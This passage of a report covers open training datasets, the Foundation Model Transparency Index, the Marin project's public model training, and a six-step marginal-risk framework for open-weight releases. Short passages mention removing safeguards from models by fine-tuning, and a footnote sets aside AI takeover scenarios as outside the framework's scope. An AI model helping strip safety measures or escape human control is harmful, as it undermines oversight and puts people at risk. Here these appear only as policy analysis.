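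Open data is still useful because it can help explain odd results. A model trained on web text from RedPajama's first version did unusually well at predicting the text in Paloma, a collection used for testing. The likely reason, according to Weber and colleagues, is that Paloma itself includes RedPajama's first version. If the training set had been secret, the score might have been mistaken for skill. Publishing data makes such checks possible but doesn't ensure that anyone does them. The RedPajama team did not thoroughly check its second version for overlap with common tests, or analyze the personal information it contains.

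By Together AI's count, people had downloaded the first version of RedPajama more than 190,000 times and built over 500 models on it by the time the second came out. The chip company Cerebras cleaned the text further and removed remaining duplicates to produce SlimPajama, a version about half the size. Ai2 included the arXiv and Stack Exchange portions in Dolma, the dataset used to train its early OLMo models.

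*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) took the idea of a shared pool further. Researchers from more than 20 institutions, including Stanford, published a raw collection even larger than RedPajama's second version, along with a fixed procedure for training and testing models on any selection from it. If two models differ only in their data, a difference in scores can be attributed to the data. The INCITE comparison with LLaMA lacked this control. The researchers also published a finished selection that others could train on directly. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on it scored 64% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. INCITE's 7-billion base model had scored 32% on HELM's shorter version of the exam, where guessing would earn 25%. The newer model trained on more than twice as many tokens, so better filtering explains only part of the improvement.

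### Whether open-weight developers disclose more

RedPajama was created because Meta had released weights without training data. To find out how common this was, CRFM and colleagues at Princeton and MIT began scoring companies on transparency in October 2023. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions, each worth one point, about its flagship model. About a third of the questions cover what went into building the model, such as data, labor and computing power. The rest cover the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and what happens after release.

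The method has changed with each edition. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they kept the same questions but asked companies to submit reports. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) found in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that this led developers to reveal new information on 16.6 questions on average. For the latest edition, published in December 2025, the researchers rewrote most of the questions and made many of them stricter. Seven companies sent reports, and the researchers compiled the other six themselves with help from an AI agent.

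| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Open-weight against closed developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | All three open developers in the top four |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Median open developer 5.5 points ahead |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Open ahead on average (50 to 35), behind at the median (32 to 37) |

The early advantage of open developers has not generally lasted. IBM, with 95 points, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs, with 66, raise the open average in 2025. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose open models were the most prominent, average 30. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives DeepSeek 32 points and Alibaba 26, while Anthropic, which does not release its weights, has 46. With only five open developers, one company can change the overall result, but it would be hard to argue from these scores that releasing weights makes a company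 forthcoming about everything else.

The fall in the overall average from 58 to 41 is harder to interpret, because only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same and the list of companies changed too. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presents it as a decline in transparency, and some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta, which scored highest in 2023, lost 29 points between the second and third editions, though the stricter questions probably explain some of that.

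Five of the index's questions matter more than the total score for the problem RedPajama tried to solve. They cover the training data's size, languages and subjects, whether an outsider has access to it, and whether the description would let someone rebuild it. IBM earned all five points. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba earned one each, for stating the size, and AI21 Labs earned none despite its high overall score. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported. The index weights all questions equally, so a company gets as much credit for publishing an organization chart as for describing its data well enough for someone to rebuild it.

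Wan and colleagues expect some improvement from the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. A summary would help copyright owners and regulators, but it wouldn't be enough to check the data for a test question or retrain the model. The index also leaves out universities and nonprofits, on the grounds that their practices differ from those of companies. It therefore doesn't score Ai2 or Marin, a project Liang co-founded to build models entirely in the open.

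## Marin, a laboratory that trains models in public

Marin is a project to build language models in public. David Hall, a research engineer, and Percy Liang started it at Stanford in 2024, and CRFM announced it in May 2025. Marin's staff publish plans, training curves and mistakes as they go, a practice they call open development. Developers of other fully open models usually publish only once the model works, when they have little reason to describe the ideas that failed. Marin's models have grown from 8 billion parameters to 535 billion.

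### One experiment from start to finish

Experiments at Marin begin as GitHub "issues", which are entries in a public list of questions and bugs. Issue 935 was about whether future models should use a safeguard called z-loss.

To predict the next token, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so all the scores can grow together until they become too large to handle well. Z-loss discourages this by adding a penalty to the error that training tries to reduce. Marin's *ZLoss vs Not* gives the penalty as α(log Z)², where Z is the sum of eᶻ over all the scores z. Log Z is at least as large as the highest score, so the penalty pulls high scores down. Marin sets the constant α to 0.0001.

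The team had left z-loss out of its first model, Marin 8B, to keep things simple. Training looked stable until a side experiment continued it with very small adjustments to the weights, and the error slowly rose. Marin reports that two fixes failed before the team measured each part of the network and found that the output layer was growing out of control. Adding z-loss fixed that run. The experiment in issue 935 then tested whether to use z-loss from the beginning, on a model with 1.4 billion parameters.

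Under Marin's guidelines, the person who opens such an issue describes the change, the size of the models and the measurements, and predicts the outcome. That person then submits the experiment as a code file, which carries the issue's number and launches every job. Before approving the experiment, a reviewer looks at the code, the result of a tiny trial run and an estimate of the full cost. Anyone can watch the training curves on the website Weights & Biases, and the researchers add their results to the issue.

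Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* concludes on issue 935 that "z-loss seems not harmful. We'll use it." This understated the benefit of z-loss. Dial (2026) explains in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that training broke down without it in later tests on unusually large amounts of text for the model's size.

The same list records attempts that achieved little, such as reformatting Wikipedia, arXiv papers and Stack Exchange pages to preserve more of their structure. Companies seldom publish such results, so other laboratories repeat the work. Many entries on the list have no conclusion, though, and the team calls one of them a loose end.

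Other groups had opened much of this process before. EleutherAI's Pythia, BigScience's BLOOM and Ai2's OLMo released data, code, training logs or checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) as well as the final weights. The Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网) points out in *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) that Marin was also not the first to show a training run live. But Marin works in the open as a matter of routine, whereas the earlier projects mostly shared their work as part of a release. Checkpoints let researchers study how a model developed. Marin's GitHub issues also show why the team chose one design over another, and outsiders can object while there is still time to change it.

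### Marin 8B and Marin 32B

The team's first large runs were much less orderly than its small experiments. The team started training before settling on a recipe and changed the recipe as it went. It called this method "Tootsie Roll", after a candy whose makers mix some of each day's batch into the next. Marin 8B trained on 12.7 trillion tokens in five unplanned phases, during which the team introduced new data, switched hardware and made several corrections. At one point Hall noticed that the model was still using a setting from Llama 2 instead of Llama 3.

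Marin 8B beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 14 of 19 tests and tied on two, averaging 66.6 to Llama's 65.3. Some of the wins were tiny, such as 74.5 to 74.4 on a test of pronouns, and the 19 tests include two versions each of two tests. Marin also warns that questions from many of these tests appear in the public datasets it trained on, and that Llama has the same problem. The scores support the claim that the two models are roughly equal. The RedPajama models did not come as close to the first LLaMA.

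Marin 32B followed in 2025. By June the team was down to one full-time engineer, who kept the run going all summer while mostly working on other things, according to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). For about 70,000 training steps, the loss (the measure of error) spiked more often than it had in the smaller model but recovered each time. Liang posted the curve, and Marin records that some people declared the run doomed while trusted experts privately said it was probably fine. The team limited the size of updates to the weights, and then had the software skip suspicious ones. Around step 80,000, the loss spiked and did not fully recover. Rebuilding the records of the optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into changes to the weights, helped for a few thousand steps, as did switching to another optimizer.

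The team fixed the instability by changing the model's attention mechanism. To set how much a token draws on earlier ones, the model multiplies a list of numbers for that token, called a query, by similar lists for the others, called keys. If these numbers grow large, the products become extreme and training becomes unstable. The team switched to the design of Alibaba's Qwen3, which includes QK-Norm, a step that rescales the queries and keys to a standard size before they are multiplied. It kept the weights it had already trained. The loss rose briefly, recovered within about 10 billion tokens and stopped spiking.

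The OLMo team and Google DeepMind, among others, had already reported that QK-Norm helped. Marin's engineers knew this, but their trial runs had gone well without it. The first lesson in Marin's account is "Pride goeth before a fall." The live audience did not find the fix, so in this case other laboratories' published findings were more useful than comments on a live chart. The team would have saved time by acting on those findings earlier.

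Two more faults appeared in the final phase of training, when developers make smaller adjustments and add better data. The model scored 54.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, about 22 points below the weakest rival. The team found that it had accidentally trained the model on copies of the test questions in a different format. This hurt the score because the model became less used to the standard format. Marin 8B had also trained on mathematics from the same collection, so its lead over Llama on GSM8K is hard to interpret.

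The other fault was in the shuffling. The software chose the next piece of data with the formula p(x) = (ax + b) mod N, where N is the number of pieces. This reaches every piece exactly once, but if a is 3 and b is 0, it reads pieces 0, 3, 6 and 9 in turn. Neighboring pieces often come from similar sources, so the model trained on long runs of similar text. The team adopted a better shuffle, replaced the contaminated mathematics data and repeated the phase. The GSM8K score rose to 69.1, and the score on a coding test rose from 29.3 to 42.7. The team also added Python code partway through the second attempt, so the gains can't be attributed to the shuffle alone.

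The finished model averaged 65.2 on 19 tests, compared with 63.2 for the fully open OLMo 2 32B, 65.1 for Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B and 68.1 for Qwen 2.5 32B. A month later Ai2 released Olmo 3, which led Marin 32B comfortably in mathematics and coding and tied with it in overall win rate on Marin's own tests.

### Open Athena, Delphi and Snowball

Hall (2026) writes in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the 32B run "somehow limped across the finish line" and showed the limits of what one employee could do on borrowed machines. Jeff Hammerbacher, the chief executive of Open Athena, then offered to bring the project into the nonprofit, which he, David Siegel and two others had founded in 2024 to give academics access to frontier AI. Marin joined in the summer of 2025, and its full-time staff grew from one to ten within about a year.

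The larger team set out to predict training results instead of improvising. It used scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to small training runs and used to forecast the loss of larger ones. A common form is L = E + A/Cᵇ, where L is the loss, C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and E, A and b are estimated from the small runs. The Delphi suite, published in May 2026, is a family of models trained for this purpose. One has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 628 billion tokens with about 10²³ operations. Marin's *About Delphi* describes it as a research artifact, not a production model. Hall reports that the scaling laws predict the performance of models 300 times larger to within 0.2%.

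*Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports a forecast loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters. By the usual convention, this means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 10.5% on a geometric average. The actual loss was slightly lower, within 1% of the forecast. That accuracy is impressive, but loss falls slowly as computing increases, so a small percentage error in loss can correspond to a sizable difference in computing. A forecast of loss also doesn't establish what a model will be able to do. Its great advantage is that anyone can check it if the team publishes it beforehand.

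The next model, Snowball, has 67 billion parameters, uses 2 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. Feuer (2026) announced it on October 29 in *Post-Training in the Open* and estimated that it was nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. The team chose the tests behind this estimate under a policy it published. Snowball's average rank among its competitors was 8.13 (lower is better), compared with 8.93 for GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The difference would need to exceed 4.14 to be statistically significant, so the two models are about equal on this evidence.

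Snowball was also Marin's first serious attempt at post-training, the work of turning a model that predicts text into a useful assistant. The team made more than 100 versions and mapped how each descended from the others. The released model's ancestry includes fourteen of them, most of which got worse on at least some tests. According to Feuer, Snowball was the first model to which researchers outside Stanford and Open Athena contributed substantially, and they came from the University of California, Berkeley, and the Jülich Supercomputing Center in Germany. So for roughly two years, people at Stanford and Open Athena did nearly all the substantial work on Marin, although outsiders could watch and comment.

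### The 535-billion-parameter run

In August 2026 the team began training Marin 535B-A23B, whose name gives its total and active parameters in billions. Like Snowball, it is a mixture of experts. An ordinary, or dense, language model uses all its weights for every token. In a mixture of experts, most layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router scores them for each token and sends it to those with the highest scores. Each layer of Marin's model has 384 experts, of which the router picks eight, plus two shared experts that process every token. The model therefore uses only about 23 billion parameters, or 4% of the total, for each token.

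This reduces computation but not memory use. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up more than a terabyte, and the experts are stored on different chips. When the router sends too many tokens to one expert, the software drops some, so they skip that expert. 虎嗅网 reports that the team kept dropped tokens to about 3%, partly by training on short passages at first, and that the shared experts reduce the damage.

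The team received 768 Nvidia GB200 chips on July 15 and wanted to make the best model it could by December. Dial, who led the design, set a tight schedule of about 25 days for preparation, 80 for training and 15 in reserve. Each week, the team asked whether it would gain more by spending another week making the software faster or by starting training immediately. It mostly kept to designs from its two previous mixture-of-experts models, which had trained without any spikes, because it put a high value on finishing.

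Before the launch, Marin trained a "scaling ladder" of four smaller models, with 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters, using about 1% of the computing planned for the main run. The team used these models to make the forecast and to look for faults. One numerical error appeared in about one step in 10,000, and only on one run in ten. Another fault was in the part of the model that converts tokens into numbers. At the chosen learning rate (which controls the size of the adjustments), that part's largest gradient spikes were six times the median, which looked harmless. Raising the rate by 20% made them 60 times the median, so the team changed how it trained that part.

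The data came from 152 open datasets totaling 25 trillion tokens. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the team removed duplicates and then any document that shared 13 consecutive words with a test answer. This was a sensible precaution after the accident with GSM8K, although exact matching misses reworded questions. The team then sorted the remaining documents into 200 groups by topic and quality, trained about 1,000 small models on different mixtures, and fitted a formula that predicts test scores from the mixture. Choosing data this way should improve the model, but it also favors whatever the chosen tests measure.

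Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) forecasts the model's score on the Paloma test collection from runs 300 times smaller. Open Athena called the forecast a lower bound on performance because the team planned to improve the model during the run, and the team did change the data mixture partway through. This makes it a weaker test of the scaling law than the forecast for the 129-billion-parameter model. A worse result would count against the law, but a better one could come from the improvements or from a law that was too pessimistic.

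In early September Hall said the run was behaving "almost boringly well" and in line with the predictions. Pretraining, the long first phase on general data, finished on November 5 after 18 trillion tokens, ahead of the planned date of December 1. Dial published the loss curve for the whole run on November 9. The next phase is post-training.

Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the changes to the weights. Training on the planned 18.75 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 23 billion × 18.75 trillion, or about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the 2.7 × 10²⁴ that the team announced. The table applies the same rule to the team's other models.

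| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marin 8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 12.7 trillion | 6 × 10²³ |
| Marin 32B | 32 billion | 32 billion | 6.4 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Snowball | 67 billion | 2 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Marin 535B-A23B | 535 billion | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The new model is 17 times the size of Marin 32B but took only about twice as much computing to train. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer must then evaluate it and reduce its risks. Marin's largest run used about a quarter that much. A dense model of the same size, trained on the same data, would have used about six times the threshold.

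As methods improve, developers can build more capable models without crossing a fixed compute threshold. Snowball used a tenth as much compute as Marin 32B, yet even before post-training it scored higher on the tests the team had used when launching Marin 32B. Marin publishes its methods, so other developers can use them too.

### Who pays, and whose laboratory it is

Marin 8B and Marin 32B were trained on computing from Google's TPU Research Cloud, a program that gives researchers time on the company's own AI chips. The Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation paid for the 535B run. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, and the team moved its software from Google's chips to Nvidia's for this run. It used 768 chips for about 80 days, or nearly 1.5 million chip-hours, far more than an ordinary university grant would cover.

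Both donors have something to gain. A successful public model advertises the chips that trained it, and Nvidia, which sells to anyone who runs open models, signed the July 2026 letter against restricting them. In the account of Marin 32B on Google's blog, the company's infrastructure is praised as "rock-solid", while Hall later recalled "cobbled-together infrastructure" on machines that Google could reclaim at any time. These descriptions can both be accurate, since the chips worked well when the team could get them. Marin's public logs let outsiders check such claims, which gives some protection against a donor's influence on the results. The logs do less to prevent dependence on donors, because few organizations can supply the millions of chip-hours such a laboratory needs.

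Marin is best described as a project that Stanford researchers founded and Open Athena now runs, with Liang connecting the two. In July 2025, when Hall worked for Stanford HAI, Kilaru and Hall (2025) still presented it as a CRFM project in *Stanford’s Marin foundation model*. Open Athena now employs every full-time engineer on the project and announces the large runs. Liang remains a Stanford professor, and the organizers of a machine-learning conference introduced him as the project's creator when he gave the talk *Marin* (Liang, 2026).

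In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), the institute's director, James Landay, argues that universities can plan beyond a product cycle and publish work for others to check, so they should build and study leading AI systems. Marin supports the case for doing such work in public, but it reached its present size only after a nonprofit took over its payroll and a billionaire's foundation supplied the chips.

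### Safety research and safety practice

Landay says of a model released with weights alone, "That's not an open model. That's open distribution." Marin also gives researchers training software that can retrieve the exact data used at any step and resume an interrupted run with bit-for-bit identical results. For Marin 8B, the team also kept a permanent checkpoint every 20,000 steps. A researcher who finds a dangerous ability can look for when it appeared, search the data for related text, and train a smaller model without that text to see whether the ability disappears.

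Kilaru and Hall are optimistic in writing that this makes it easy for researchers to understand how particular data affects a model. Knowing which data a model was trained on just before it acquired an ability doesn't establish which passages were responsible, and few laboratories could repeat the 535B run with a change in its data. The smaller Delphi models are probably more useful for such experiments, if the behavior being studied appears in small models.

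Marin did little safety work on Marin 32B. On the model card, the page that accompanies the download, Marin states that the model "has not undergone safety tuning or evaluation", recommends caution and advises against fully autonomous use. The lack of evaluation matters more than the lack of tuning. Anyone with the weights can remove safety tuning, and people who download a base model often want it untuned. But a developer who tests for dangerous abilities before a release can still decide not to release the model.

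A laboratory that promises to publish everything has also largely decided to release a model before training begins. It could still withhold a particular model's weights, but by then its data, code and design would already be public. In 2022 Liang and colleagues proposed widening access in stages, each with conditions such as a safety standard. Under Marin's guidelines for experiments, a reviewer checks the code and a trial result, taking cost into account, but the guidelines include no step for assessing how the resulting model could be misused.

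For the models so far, this probably matters little. People could already download Qwen 2.5 32B, which scored higher than Marin 32B on average, and Snowball trails similar open-weight models by the team's own estimate. General test scores are only indirect evidence about dangerous abilities, but a malicious user seldom has a reason to switch to a generally weaker model. Marin's most distinctive contribution is its method. Marin explains how to choose a data mixture and rescue a failing training run, which nobody can learn from Qwen's weights. That knowledge could help a university, a small company or a group that wants a model without safeguards, and comparing Marin's weights with those of rival models does not measure this benefit.

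## The marginal-risk framework, step by step

The case for releasing Marin's weights depends on how they compare with what people can already download. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton centered their December 2023 policy brief on this kind of comparison. Two months later, they and a larger group of co-authors published a six-step method for making it.

### From policy brief to method

In the brief, Stanford HAI asks how much risk open models add compared with closed models and with older technologies such as search engines. Much of the answer concerns where an attack is easiest to stop. Disinformation is harder to spread than to write, so the brief recommends acting through the platforms that control its reach. Making a pathogen requires a laboratory, equipment and experience as well as instructions, so screening the customers of companies that sell synthetic DNA may work better.

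Stanford HAI treats non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material as a different case. Open image models had already made these much easier to produce, while closed models had relatively effective safeguards. But image models take far less computing to train than large language models, so a licensing rule for the most compute-intensive models would not cover the ones used to make these images.

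Rules that look neutral can also hurt open developers more than closed ones. An example is a law that makes developers liable for whatever users generate, or requires them to watermark it. A closed developer can try to comply because it runs the model itself, but an open developer can't stop users from fine-tuning the model, which can remove the watermark. Stanford HAI also warns against basing regulation on weights alone, because hostile groups could train an equivalent model from published data and code, both of which Marin releases.

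The brief treats benefits and harms unevenly. It calls the benefits of open models "clear" and the weakness of the evidence for harm "striking", but its economic figures are for open-source software and for generative AI as a whole, and neither measures what open models contribute.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) were more even-handed in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They called the size of the economic benefits "largely undocumented" and urged competition regulators to measure it. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, published the work in July 2024 as a position paper, which argues for a view instead of reporting experiments. Several of the 25 authors worked for organizations that release or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI.

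### Five properties of open models

Kapoor and colleagues call any open-weight model open, even if its license forbids some uses or excludes some users, for instance by age. They count all other models as closed. They admit that this is a simplification, and the brief had divided access into seven levels, three of them with downloadable weights.

The Stanford researchers find five differences between open and closed models. More people can access open models, as the LLaMA leak showed, and users can customize them more easily and run them locally. The developer can't rescind access later and normally can't monitor or moderate use.

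Two of these differences are smaller than they seem. Customers can also weaken a closed model's safeguards if its developer sells fine-tuning. An open developer has slightly more influence over how its model is used when customers rent it from a specialized hosting company, because the host knows which model it is running and can cooperate with the developer.

All five properties have good and bad uses. A team can fine-tune a model to improve its Thai or to remove its refusals. Even irreversibility helps researchers, because they can repeat an experiment on the same model years later, whereas developers of closed models regularly retire them. But it also makes a mistaken release permanent. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. They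 wrote this guide for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models.

The properties also reinforce one another. Tse and colleagues note that few people have the computing power and skill to fine-tune the largest models, but one capable team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for everyone else.

Capability is not one of the five properties, since closed models have it too. Kapoor and colleagues expect more capable models to bring larger opportunities and greater potential for misuse. Two models with all five properties can therefore differ greatly in how much harm they could do.

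### Five benefits and their caveats

Kapoor and colleagues derive five benefits from these properties, and they qualify all but one.

| Benefit | Argument | Caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading decisions about acceptable behavior | Users can change rules that a closed developer would set alone | None |
| Innovation | Companies can adapt a model to private data without sharing it | Open developers generally lack the user feedback that closed developers collect, and varied versions reduce economies of scale |
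| Science | Researchers can study the weights and repeat earlier work | Many questions also require the training data |
| Transparency | Outsiders can examine the model directly | Weights don't reveal data sources, labor practices, energy use or effects on society |
| Less monoculture and market concentration | Varied models are less likely to fail together, and more companies can compete to sell applications | Training is expensive (about $6 million for Llama 2 at cloud prices), and the markets for chips and computing stay concentrated |

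The missing caveat matters. Letting thousands of downstream developers decide what a model may do takes power away from one company. But some of them will decide badly, and the people harmed will have no more say than before.

In a monoculture, many applications depend on the same product, so one flaw can make them all fail at once. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that created huge security risks because so many computers used the same families of processors. Customizing open models should make applications more varied, but a popular open model can itself become a monoculture. Tse and colleagues warn that flaws in a few open base models can spread to a large share of applications, and that a fix reaches only the developers who choose to install it. A closed developer can repair its model for everyone at once.

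### Borrowing from computer security

To assess the risks, Kapoor and colleagues adapted threat modeling, the practice of working out how someone might attack a system and what to do about it. Microsoft has had written procedures for this since 1999. Shostack's *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* describes a four-stage version in which engineers draw a diagram of how data moves through a product, list the threats to each part, choose a remedy for each threat, and check the result.

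Shostack later turned the practice into four questions, which first appeared in their modern form in the 2014 book that Kapoor and colleagues cite. Shostack (2024) explains in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* that a team should determine what it is working on, what could go wrong, what it will do about that, and whether it did a good job.

None of these questions is about what attackers could do without the product. An engineer who secures a payment system has little need to know, because the company must fix the system's weaknesses whether or not thieves have other targets. The marginal-risk framework adds this comparison with a baseline to threat modeling, and the comparison has caused most of the controversy. The framework also differs in who can act on the results. A software company can redesign or patch its product, but once a model's weights are public,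 others, such as email providers and the police, must carry out many of the remedies.

### The six steps

Threat identification turns a general worry, such as hacking, into a specific misuse vector that describes the attackers, their resources and their method. This keeps people from treating separate dangers as one. Finding flaws in software and writing malware are both cyber risks, for example, but a model may help much more with one than with the other. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) specifies a type of attacker, a type of target and a method for each of its scenarios. Open developers will find this step harder than most developers will. Shostack notes that makers of widely used software struggle to estimate attackers' resources and motives because the threats vary so much from one customer to another.

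The second step establishes the existing risk. The analyst uses evidence of how often the harm already happens without open models, and how serious it is, to set a baseline. Without one, people may blame a model for harm that would have happened anyway. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets its baseline from historical frequencies, case studies and expert review, and only then adds AI to the scenario. Its baseline assumes that attackers don't use language models at all, so it measures the effect of AI in general. Measuring the effect of releasing weights would require a further comparison.

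Next, the analyst lists existing defenses, such as spam filters and laws against distributing abuse images, and estimates how much of the threat would get past them. This prevents people from confusing a model's output with actual harm, since phishing emails that a spam filter catches don't defraud anyone.

This is easy to do carelessly. In the brief, Stanford HAI argues that targeted phishing emails are dangerous because of malware, and that browsers and operating systems have several layers of protection against it. But many fraudsters send no malware and use only persuasive text to get an employee to pay a false invoice. The 2025 cybersecurity scenarios include this kind of fraud.

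In the fourth step, evidence of marginal risk, the analyst uses the results of the first three to look for evidence that attackers do more harm with the open model than they would without it. The model may duplicate what people can already get, as when it repeats biology from Wikipedia. It may create a problem that existing defenses can handle. Or it may create a new danger, or increase an old one beyond what defenders can handle, as when police face a flood of AI-generated abuse images.

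This comparison helps analysts avoid counting old dangers as new or assuming that a closed release would have been safe. Users have bypassed the safeguards on closed models, so an analyst comparing an open release with an API has to establish how well the API's controls work in practice.

Finding no evidence at this step does not show that the added risk is small. Stanford HAI acknowledged this in the brief, and Kapoor and colleagues said that the studies they judged incomplete were not necessarily wrong. In August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* said it was still unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones.

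In the fifth step, the analyst estimates how easily society could defend itself against the new risk. This means considering which defenses people could build or improve, including tools that use the same models, and how much risk would remain. Skipping this step would amount to assuming that only attackers adapt. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and count on a good defense that nobody has paid for. Defenses can also take longer to deploy than attacks, since attackers can use the weights on the day of release, while a hospital may take years to replace its software. Tse and colleagues accept that open release can strengthen defenders, but they say the net effect depends on whether defenses spread faster than models improve and reach attackers.

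The last step is to state the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly models will improve, how cheap they will become to run, and how readily attackers will adopt them. According to Tufts University's *Overview of Threat Modeling*, a threat model normally includes assumptions that people can check later. When the conditions behind a conclusion are stated, two researchers can see that they disagree about, say, the attackers' skill and not about the model, and others can tell when the conclusion no longer holds. If a conclusion about an open release no longer holds, however, people can only improve their defenses or decide differently about the next model.

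### How the baseline decides the verdict

Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk in words. One can also write it as a formula, in notation that is not theirs:

M(b) = E[H | release] − E[H | b]

Here H is the harm from one misuse vector over a set period, and b is the baseline. E is the expected value, the average of all possible outcomes weighted by probability. M can be negative if a release helps defenders more than attackers.

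Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals with only web search would carry out 10 successful attacks of some kind each year. They would carry out 11 if they also had closed models, 13 if they had existing open models as well, and 13.5 after a new model's release.

| Baseline | Attacks a year at baseline | Attacks the release adds | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 10 | 3.5 | 35% |
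| Web search and closed models | 11 | 2.5 | 23% |
| Web search, closed models and existing open models | 13 | 0.5 | 4% |

If a government tolerated one extra attack a year, the model would pass when compared with existing open models and fail when compared with web search or closed models, even though the model and the criminals are the same in each comparison.

The 3.5 includes one attack that closed models add and two that earlier open models add, so it measures the effect of AI as a whole on this crime. The 2.5 measures the effect of open models as a group. Only the 0.5 depends on the developer's decision about this model. A developer can therefore reasonably focus on the 0.5, but a legislature considering a general policy on open weights has reason to look at the 2.5. However, a new law could not recall the earlier models, so it would prevent only the 0.5 and whatever later releases would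 have added.

The framework allows all of these comparisons. Its second and third steps describe a world without open models, but in the fourth an analyst may use other baselines, including hypothetical ones. The analyst can therefore fit the baseline to the decision, but can also choose one that makes the result look favorable.

The estimate also depends on what rivals will do. If another company would publish an equivalent model a month later, this release adds 0.5 attacks a year for only one month, or about 0.04 attacks. This argument, which people also made about the race to build something like Alpaca, is only as reliable as the forecast of what rivals will do.

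Developers use different baselines. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that some developers use human performance or an earlier state of the world, while others use their own previous model or their competitors' models. They warn that a shifting baseline can hide a rise in total risk. Measuring risk against a baseline has a precedent in European transport regulation, which requires that a new system pose no more risk than the existing state of the art. Read strictly, that rule would not allow even 0.5 extra attacks.

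The smallest difference in the example is also the hardest to measure. If attacks happen independently, a yearly count that averages 13 will typically vary by about 3.6 (the square root of 13) by chance. Detecting an increase of 0.5 at the usual level of statistical significance would take roughly 400 years of records before the release and another 400 after it. For an increase from 10 to 13.5, seven or eight years on each side would be enough. A steady crime rate after a release is therefore weak evidence that the release did no harm, and analysts have to rely largely on experiments and expert estimates.

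Putting numbers into the formula can make such estimates look more exact than they are. Shostack criticizes DREAD, a scoring scheme that Microsoft once added to its threat models, for using numbers without defining their scales, which made judgments look like calculations.

### What the framework leaves out

Kapoor and colleagues say the framework is not a complete method for deciding whether to release a model. It has no way to weigh added benefits against added risks, or to count what society loses when a developer withholds a model. In the example, the analysis ends with an estimate of 0.5 attacks, and someone still has to judge whether that is acceptable for a model that also helps hospitals and researchers. The brief's objections to burdensome rules depend on such a judgment, so evidence of low marginal risk supports them but is not enough to establish them.

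The framework also covers only risks that people already know about. This gap matters more for open models than for closed ones, because a developer that discovers an unexpected danger in a closed model can restrict access to it. In principle, the formula could account for this by counting harm over many years, but an analyst would then have to put a value on the ability to restrict access later, and the six steps include no method for doing so.

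Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk in terms of intentional misuse, so their framework doesn't cover accidents, such as when a company unintentionally weakens a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on harmless data. Tse and colleagues include accidents in their guide.

Kapoor and colleagues add that analysts can't force anyone to act, even when they can identify who should. To reduce the number of sexual deepfakes, the developer of an open image model would have to work with social media companies and with sites such as CivitAI, where people share customized image models. An assessment that assumes these companies and sites will cooperate will understate the risk until they do.

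In a footnote, the paper sets aside scenarios in which AI systems take control from people, calling them speculative. The method would be hard to apply to them anyway. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that loss of control has no baseline in the usual sense, since it can't happen without AI. An analyst could still compare an open release with a closed release of the same model. Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Someone who regards an AI takeover as the main danger may accept every step of a misuse assessment and still think the release unsafe.

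## What the framework found when applied in 2024

Kapoor and colleagues used their six steps to grade seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse that researchers had linked to open models, and judged six of them incomplete. They also made two short assessments with the same steps, finding that open models added little risk in one case and a considerable amount in the other. This evidence concerns models available in 2023, such as Llama 2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion.

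### Seven studies of misuse

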